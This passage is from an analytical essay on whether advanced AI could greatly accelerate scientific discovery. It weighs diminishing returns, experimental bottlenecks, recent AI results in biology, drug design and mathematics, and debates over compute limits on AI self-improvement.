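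Chollet illustrates this with a simple simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 points of effort to put into the most valuable combination of discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet argues that the same decline would affect an AI doing research on AI. Each discovery would make it faster, but the next would be worth less, and its progress would eventually slow to almost nothing unless it also received exponentially growing resources.

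In *François Chollet*, an interview excerpt from AI Podcast Clips, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck.

The simulation is weak evidence, because Chollet built the decline into it. If the number of discoveries is finite and researchers take the best ones first, later discoveries must be worth less. He chose the random values because he had no data. He considers that new fields open up new discoveries, but he assumes these openings follow the same pattern. His claim that science progresses linearly is also an impression, since nobody has a unit for measuring how well people understand physics.

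Yudkowsky replied to a later essay by Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and even a very talented player who had to reinvent it alone would lose to a professional. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky also compares humans with chimpanzees, whose smaller brains leave them with vastly less power over their surroundings.

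This suggests a gap in Chollet's evidence. Over the history of science, researchers gained better tools and more colleagues but never became much more intelligent, so a superintelligence might break the trend. But Go is a very favourable example because its rules are completely known and a computer can simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero never had to wait for an experiment.

Chollet concedes that an AI's progress could be linear, as in science, if its resources grew exponentially, and better than linear if they grew fast enough.

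### Outgrowing the decline

Forethought expects resources to grow that fast. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much. In 2025, it estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the number of equally good models that a given amount of computing power could run was growing about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 every year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

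The second of these estimates rests partly on prices. The price of matching an early ChatGPT model's score on a test of general knowledge fell 500-fold in less than three years. A cheaper model with the same score may not be an equally good researcher, so useful research effort could grow much more slowly.

Forethought's argument doesn't depend on the full 25-fold growth. In its conservative scenario, AIs match the research ability of all human scientists combined just as companies can no longer carry out larger training runs. After that, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, with no feedback loop in which AIs help improve AI software faster. Even so, research effort grows about ten-million-fold over ten years.

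Forethought's calculation accounts for falling research productivity, using figures from Bloom and colleagues for how much harder each advance is than the last. It also allows for duplicated work by assuming that 100 times as much research in a year yields only about 30 times the progress. On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. Ten-million-fold growth would be enough for more than 300 years of progress. Discovery can therefore speed up even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, as long as research effort grows much faster than the difficulty.

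The result depends on how sharply returns diminish at levels of effort nobody has observed. In a footnote, Forethought tries a more pessimistic formula, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the speed of progress. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. This is barely above the required tenfold speedup and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and Forethought admits that the case is no longer clear.

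### How far thinking can replace experiments

So far these calculations treat research as nothing but thought. Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experimental capacity, L is thinking, Y is the resulting amount of research, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of experiments. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable, and when it is far below zero, each is nearly useless without the other, like planes and pilots.

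If ρ is −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(a/K + (1 − a)/L). Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that Y is also 1. As thinking grows without limit, the second term disappears and Y approaches K/a. With K still at 1, unlimited thinking doubles the amount of research if a is 0.5 and raises it tenfold if a is 0.1. This is Amdahl's law again, with a as the share of the work that doesn't get faster. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling.

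Forethought cites American figures according to which about 70% of research spending goes on labour. If a is therefore 0.3 and experimental capacity stays fixed, the formula gives these results:

| ρ | Research with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| −0.67 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 126 | no ceiling |
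| 0.5 | 6.3 | 503 | no ceiling |

The share of spending is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row is right. But the choice of row determines whether more thinking alone could produce a century of progress in a decade, which by the earlier estimate takes about 124 times today's research. If ρ is zero, 1,000 times as much thinking is enough, even with today's laboratories. If ρ is −1, experimental capacity must also grow to at least 37 times today's level, however much thinking is done.

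Forethought allows for physical limits by using the formula with ρ at zero, which already assumes that there is no ceiling. With that assumption, it finds that fixed laboratories would raise the thinking required for a tenfold speedup by a factor of about four, which it rounds up to ten to be cautious. Ten million is still far more than this requires.

There is little direct evidence on ρ in research. The best-studied comparison is with workers and machines in the economy as a whole. Robert Chirinko reviewed the estimates in 2008 and concluded that most of the evidence supported values equivalent to a ρ between about −1.5 and −0.67, though some later economists have found a ρ above zero. If research were similar, unlimited thinking with today's laboratories would increase it only two- to sixfold. But these estimates come from ordinary production and fairly small changes in the mix of workers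 and machines, so they may not apply to a laboratory with a million times as much thinking per experiment.

The value of ρ probably also depends on how much time researchers have. In the first month, an AI has to work with existing equipment. Over ten years it can invent methods that need fewer animals or none, as Amodei expects. Thinking can then replace experiments much more easily. This favours scenarios that take years over those that take days.

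Experimental capacity would also grow. Forethought expects AIs to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results, and people, and later robots, to run many more of them. If an AI needed half as many rounds of experiments and each took half as long, the same laboratories would do four times as much useful work, and the 37-fold increase would require about nine times as many laboratories. That would be a huge expansion for one decade, but it is not obviously impossible if people badly want the results. Costs may not keep falling, though. McCarty reports that the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen further since 2020.

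Forethought's other answer is that progress is an average over all fields. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, it argues, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and subjects that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth. That may be true, but a field that becomes very productive can also shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and Forethought concedes in a footnote that this complicates the calculation. The average is also of little use to someone waiting for a particular discovery. A century of progress in mathematics would help a patient with Alzheimer's disease only if some of it made experiments on the disease faster or unnecessary.

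## What AI has discovered so far in laboratories and in mathematics

Today's AI is not superintelligent, but researchers use it so much that its record is some evidence on the first three premises: that existing data do not settle the open questions, that computation can't replace the missing experiments, and that experiments have a minimum duration. The broadest study of that record is *AI in Science* by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. It analyses about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, inventories 2,690 specialised AI models such as AlphaFold, and surveys 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

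Nearly half of the researchers said they used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. And 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

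This is what Amdahl's law predicts when only the thinking gets faster. Someone who saves seven hours of a 45-hour week does the same work in 38, a speedup of about 18%. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, subtracting a quarter of them leaves a speedup of about 13%.

A backlog would also grow if AI produced many ideas that weren't worth testing, so a longer one doesn't prove that good ideas are waiting for laboratories. Codreanu, who led the study with two others, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. He thinks AI could also help to rank them by feasibility, novelty and likely value. For a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year, a better ranking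 is much more useful than another hundred ideas. At present, AI may be making the choice of ideas worse, since about half of the respondents said it encouraged them to take on safer projects.

The survey has other weaknesses. Its respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a trial in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, when it had added 19%. AI has improved since then, but that does not make people better at estimating the time it saves. Google also has an interest in the results, and 15 of the study's 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. This is a reason to be careful with the seven-hour figure, but less of a reason to doubt the backlog,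 because reporting one does little to help Google sell Gemini.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

In May 2026 the journal *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that help biologists form and test hypotheses. In one, Google's Co-Scientist, AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank them in a tournament (Tech Times, *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks*, 2026). Google's researchers asked it for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. It proposed 30, and experts narrowed the list. The researchers then tested five on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and three showed some effect.

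The result of three out of five is hard to interpret because many cancer drugs harm leukaemia cells in a dish at some dose. To know how much Co-Scientist had contributed, the researchers would have had to test drugs that similar experts had chosen without it, or a random sample of cancer drugs.

A smaller project at Stanford University did include a comparison of this kind. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, and Gary Peltz, who led the work, chose two drug targets himself. In tiny liver-like tissues grown from human cells, two of the three AI suggestions reduced the scarring and neither of Peltz's did, though with only five choices, luck could explain the difference. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, suppressed 91% of the changes that a scar-promoting signal had caused in how the cells packed their DNA.

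Co-Scientist's most striking result matched one that scientists had already reached by experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how a certain type of parasitic DNA spreads between species of bacteria. Before they published, they put the question to Co-Scientist, and two days later it ranked their answer first. A paper the team had published in 2023 already contained an important clue, and Penadés accepted that the pieces were in the literature. This is a good counterexample to the first premise, because nobody outside his team had put the pieces together. But Penadés knew the answer was right only because his team had done the experiments.

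The other system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory run by Sam Rodriques, the biologist whose project was ruined by a rubber gasket. Robin looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature, suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs. People ran the experiments. Robin then analysed the results and proposed a second set of drugs. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Nobody has yet shown that it helps patients with macular degeneration.

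Blekhman accepts that both systems did in hours what would take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking in one cycle of discovery from 872–937 human hours to less than two hours. That is more than 400 times faster, but the whole project still took about two and a half months from idea to submitted paper.

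Nine hundred hours is about 22 weeks' work for one person. If the estimate is right and nothing else had changed, a lone researcher without Robin would have needed about 33 weeks instead of 11, three times as long. Five researchers sharing the thinking would have needed 15 to 16 weeks, only 1.4 times as long. No team attempted the project without Robin, so the 900 hours remain an estimate by people who built it.

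Both teams also chose questions that suit a language model. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that the teams present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, such as "this drug will work for that disease." The drugs already existed, so researchers could buy them and test them on cells within weeks. A hypothesis about what causes macular degeneration over thirty years would be much harder to test.

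Progress is faster when a computer can do the testing. On the same day, Google published a third system in *Nature*, called Empirical Research Assistance, which writes thousands of versions of a program and scores each on existing data. It produced 14 models that forecast Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and 40 new methods of analysing measurements from single cells that outperformed the best human-designed methods on a public leaderboard. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines: AI agents and the new validation bottleneck in science*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the working day by reviewing what their agents did overnight, which is plausible if their experiments can finish in that time.

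### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to the AI model Claude, working with "only high-level direction" from scientists. The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

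One agent flagged a gene from a virus that infects bacteria. The gene was beside a long row of evenly spaced repeats, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's staff then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, as The Free Press Journal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. The staff don't know what the system does. Amodei called the finding preliminary but said it might be a new mechanism for editing genes. The biologist Aaron Engelhart said the results neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain exactly what is happening, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

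Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, whereas one person works about 500 hours in three months. So the agents were probably less efficient than a specialist, and finished sooner because so many worked at once. They could work in parallel because each could examine a gene without waiting for another to finish.

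A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing the next year. His group had not published its findings, but had shown Claude drafts and unpublished results while using it for coding and writing. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, though he said he couldn't be sure and that coincidences happen.

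Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The company thought Claude's main contribution was linking the enzyme to the RNA molecules and a second protein. Mestre said his group had made that link more than a year before. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Without a full record of what the agents did, outsiders can't tell whether Mestre's work influenced the agents.

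The answer matters a great deal for judging how much credit Mestre deserves and how capable Claude is. It matters less for the first premise, because the evidence already existed on either account. The sequences were in databases, and both groups used data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the viral RNA in an infected microbe. Existing data were enough to find the system, but researchers have not been able to explain it from those data alone. Biologists took 25 years to get from first observing CRISPR's odd repeats to making a tool. If Claude and Anthropic's laboratory do the same with this system in three years, that will be better evidence of fast discovery than the 21 hours.

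### Novices and robots

Anthropic's staff knew how to handle cells and DNA. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) instead describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to do a series of biology tasks with the internet alone, or with the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group (roughly five people). With numbers this small, the difference was not statistically significant.

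So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The result suggests that written advice was a poor substitute for practice in 2025. AI models have improved a lot since then, and there seems to be no comparable trial of the 2026 models.

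Robots could remove the need for trained hands. The best-known attempt is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which mixes and heats powders, examines the products with X-rays and tries another recipe if the first one fails. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. The following year a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes it had probably made a known compound with its atoms arranged partly at random, and that the software had mistaken this for a new compound with the same atoms in a regular order.

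The Berkeley group agreed that a person could have analysed the data better, but maintained that the project had shown what an automated laboratory can do. Both sides accept that the robots worked quickly. If the critics are right, the mistake was in interpreting the data, where a more intelligent system would have helped most. Such a system might have detected that the X-ray patterns fitted both arrangements and requested another measurement.

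Later robotic laboratories have produced less disputed results. Such a laboratory normally mixes some chemicals, waits up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measures the product. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University instead varied the mixture continuously as it flowed through the equipment and took a measurement every half-second. The reactions were no faster, but the equipment spent much less time idle and collected at least ten times as much data in the same time.

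In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an automated search for a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds. The search cut the cost by 40%, though for only one protein. Robots can make each round much larger, but the rounds still happen one after another.

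These examples come from chemistry and from mixtures of molecules in small wells, where experiments are easier to automate. James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can carry out only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers.

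### AI-designed drugs

Drugs are a harder test of AI's predictions because they eventually have to be tried in patients. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, may be the drug furthest along in development for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for safety testing. More than four years later, in June 2025, it published the first results on whether the drug works.

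The trial had 71 patients in four groups and lasted 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and a larger trial is needed to test whether the effect is real and lasts.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted how many AI-discovered drugs from biotechnology companies had passed each phase of trials by the end of 2023. In Phase 1, the safety phase, 21 of 24 succeeded, more than usual. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, compared with the usual rate of about 30%, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere between 12% and 74%. On these figures, AI seems better at designing a safe molecule than at choosing the right target, which agrees with Greka's view that choosing the target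 is the difficult part. BenevolentAI's eczema drug, for instance, was safe but did not help patients in its 2023 trial.

Computation contributed more to the design of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. The software company Schrödinger helped to design it with physics-based simulations and some machine learning, and in December 2025 Takeda, which owns the drug, reported success in two Phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on how loosely the term is defined. Computation did replace many experiments, because chemists made only a small fraction of the molecules they had assessed on a computer, but the drug still needed clinical trials. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule.

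### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for patients to respond or cells to grow, so if AI is as limited in mathematics as it is in medicine, slow experiments can't be the main obstacle to its discoveries.

AI has been far less limited in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems whose answers a computer can check. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best AI scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

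The first score was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors can explain only a small part of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system would still have scored 58%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, which is a better reason for caution about its own models' scores.

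Research results are stronger evidence than exam results, because exam problems have known answers. In September 2026 OpenAI said that thousands of agents, running for about 88 hours, had made significant progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Free Press Journal noted that the result covered only part of the problem and that no one had independently verified it. As with the enzyme, credit was disputed, because a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution.

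On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. According to The Next Web, they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

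A day after the release, nobody had published a count of how many of the 722 results independent mathematicians had confirmed. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each result, checking all 722 would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years' work for one person. Only the results with complete Lean proofs take almost no human time to check, and even then a mathematician has to read the formal statement to make sure that the computer checked the theorem the manuscript claims.

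AI has sped up the checking of mathematical proofs as well as the ideas behind them. Until recently, proofs that a computer can check were very slow to write. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the densest way to stack spheres, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. Hales and a large team finished a computer-checkable version in 2014. In 2025 an AI system from the company Math Inc. wrote a Lean proof of an important theorem about prime numbers in three weeks. Experts had already worked on that proof for 18 months and completed only part of it.

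A proof checker can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it is a new discovery. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them, but it had found these in published papers that Bloom didn't know about. AI systems have since solved some of the problems that were still open.

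### Why mathematics moved faster

The contrast fits the difficulty argument. AI has advanced fastest where it can test ideas on a computer, and its untested ideas have piled up where testing requires an experiment. Checking by computer also helps during training, because developers can give a model millions of problems and reward it automatically for each correct answer. To train a model the same way to predict the effects of new drugs, they would need laboratory experiments to determine the rewards.

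A rival explanation is that AI companies have invested less in laboratories. They have spent heavily on mathematics and programming for years, whereas Anthropic opened its biology laboratory in 2026. The drug industry spends well over $200 billion a year on research, but little of that pays for experiments designed to teach an AI. Protein structure prediction supports this explanation. After biologists had collected some $17 billion worth of measurements, AI solved the problem about as decisively as it has since solved FrontierMath.

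The two explanations overlap, since companies invested in mathematics first partly because checking is cheap. If checking a proof takes ten cents' worth of computing, the $100,000 it costs to measure one protein structure would pay for a million checks. More money would pay for more robots, bigger rounds of tests and faster turnaround. That could narrow the gap between mathematics and much of chemistry and cell biology within a few years, but money could do much less for studies of ageing.

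The empirical sciences also differ greatly from one another. In the economics paper *AI in Science* (2026), which has the same title as the Google study, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast data-rich biology with physics, where results that contradict current theory are rare. They expect AI to help more with designing things, as AlphaFold does, than with finding new questions.

Some scientists are now looking for questions outside mathematics that need no new experiments. *Η AI φτιάχνει χάρτη για τα προβλήματα*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews, describes the Scientific Challenge Atlas, a list of problems that AI might solve with existing data. Its creators include Karthik Duraisamy, whose essay on bottlenecks was discussed earlier, and Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who believes that existing data contain discoveries nobody has noticed. The creators hope for solutions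 within 6 to 12 months.

The first four problems are from physics, and range from extremely hard quantum calculations to the possible complexity of certain geometric spaces. The creators estimate that solving them would take 1 to 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes) or up to about a billion hours of supercomputer time. These problems are close to mathematics, so solving them would be only weak evidence about what AI can do in medicine. If later versions of the list include questions about disease and AI answers those too, the first premise will look much weaker.

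### Could AI slow science?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI might slow science down, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it speeds science up at least a little. They point to what they call the production–progress paradox: the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most measures progress has been steady or has slowed. They conclude that a shortage of papers is not what holds science back, so using AI to write more of them would not remove the bottleneck.

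More papers could lengthen the queue, because scientists have limited time to read. In crowded fields they tend to cite work that is already famous, so a new idea has less chance of being noticed. AI also makes it easier to publish mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor have collected examples from 30 fields, affecting more than 600 papers, in which researchers tested a machine-learning model on data that had leaked from its training set, which made the model seem more accurate than it was.

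Their deeper worry is that accurate predictions can take the place of understanding. Astronomers who believed that the planets went round the Earth kept their theory for centuries by adding circles to each orbit. With AI, they could have fitted the observations even better, and might have taken longer to give the theory up.

A study of about 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably did not cause all of the difference in output. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, and it matches what scientists told Codreanu and colleagues about safer projects.

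The economist Noah Smith takes the opposite view in *A golden age of science is coming*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He argues that the supply of able researchers has always limited science, and that AI removes this limit because people can build more chips and run more agents. Even if many agents can't solve a single problem much faster, they can work on different problems at the same time. Smith accepts that returns may eventually diminish. His argument answers the complaint that ideas are getting harder to find, but more agents would also write more papers, which is what worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

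A better reply is that the bottleneck they describe is human attention. An AI that can read every paper in a field doesn't have to rely on the famous ones, and it could check for data leakage and other errors before anyone builds on a result. If AIs did most of the research, they also wouldn't need to publish papers to get promoted. So the argument is much stronger for the next few years, while people still run science, than for a world with superintelligence.

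AI can't yet check other people's work reliably, even when it needs only a computer to do so. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested leading AI systems on reproducing 93 published papers from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 papers. All the systems did worst at validation, which includes obtaining the paper's key results and showing how someone could verify them. A superintelligence would presumably do far better, but if a paper's data were wrong and nothing in the paper revealed it, someone would still have to repeat the experiment to find out.

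## Whether AI research is subject to the same limits

In rapid-discovery scenarios, AI systems usually design better AI systems first, and the resulting superintelligence then turns to medicine or physics. The fifth premise of the difficulty argument is that this first stage is slow too. Few people who work on AI deny that AI research needs experiments, but they disagree about how much this would slow a very large number of automated researchers (AI systems that do AI research).

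### Experiments that run on computers

In a typical experiment, AI researchers change a model's design or training data, train the model, and measure whether it has improved. They don't have to wait for anything to grow, and a small test may take only minutes. They can also copy the set-up exactly, run hundreds of versions at once, and stop the bad ones early.

But every copy needs chips. If an experiment takes 1,000 chips for a day, a company with 100,000 chips can run 100 of them a day, and adding a million automated researchers doesn't change that number. Experiments already use most of the computing power available for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training of its models took 10%.

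The largest experiments are more like laboratory work. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one, so adding chips shortens training only up to a point.

Researchers could avoid much of this wait if small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted an overall measure of GPT-4's error from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Specific abilities were harder to predict. On a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or by how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

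### The dispute over computing power

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the objection that a fixed supply of chips would stop AI research from accelerating. On this view, automated researchers would soon make the best possible use of every experiment, and progress would then slow because new ideas get harder to find and need more experiments.

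Davidson makes the objection precise with the substitution formula that Forethought also applied to science in general, where ρ measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. He gives thinking and computing power equal weight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce 100-fold. With the number of chips fixed, the formula gives these speeds of progress, as multiples of today's:

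| ρ | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI, which raised the objection, used a value of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The difference matters less at first than later. A hundredfold increase in thinking makes progress about four times as fast with Epoch's value and six to ten times as fast with Davidson's.

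He has several reasons for rejecting the figures from manufacturing. They cover only small changes in the mix of workers and machines, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. He mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as the best. Their median answer was six times. He also points out that research needs experiments, not chips as such. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

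A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that the computing power these need does not fall as the largest models grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress requires a steady supply of such experiments. But the number of researchers and the total computing power both grew enormously in those years, so the record doesn't show what would happen if only the amount of thinking increased.

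Davidson's range for ρ depends partly on the conclusion he uses it to support. He rejects values below −0.2 largely because they would cap progress at about 30 times today's speed or less, which he finds implausible after talking to AI researchers about what abundant thinking could do. A sceptic would accept the low cap, and Forethought acknowledges that this position deserves more study. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite bottlenecks at 10 to 40%, where an explosion means that AI software improves in under a year by the equivalent of having 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

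Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. They estimated the percentage increase in a company's computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. Thinking can replace computing power without a ceiling if this figure is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

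Their main model gave 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power substitute easily for each other. A second model, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper.

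If the estimate of 2.58 is right, an explosion on fixed chips is at least possible. If the value is near zero, such an explosion could happen only if each advance made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts research computing at nine times training computing, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate in particular could then be badly wrong.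 Only the companies have the data to determine the actual ratio.

### Improvements that only work at scale

Fixed computing power could also limit progress because some improvements to algorithms may produce gains only in ever larger training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones.

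Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a model's capability is 10,000 when the quality of its algorithms and the computing power used to train it are both 100. Suppose also that doubling the quality of the algorithms alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 40,000. Automated researchers could then produce much better algorithms and gain little until somebody built more chips.

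They also suggest why the world may not be like this. Companies have looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. A later article from Forethought nevertheless estimates that algorithms might improve only half as fast if computing power for training stayed constant, and concedes that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion.

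### Slow corporations

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approached the dispute with a thought experiment about three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | similar to leading AI companies today | like the world's 100 best |
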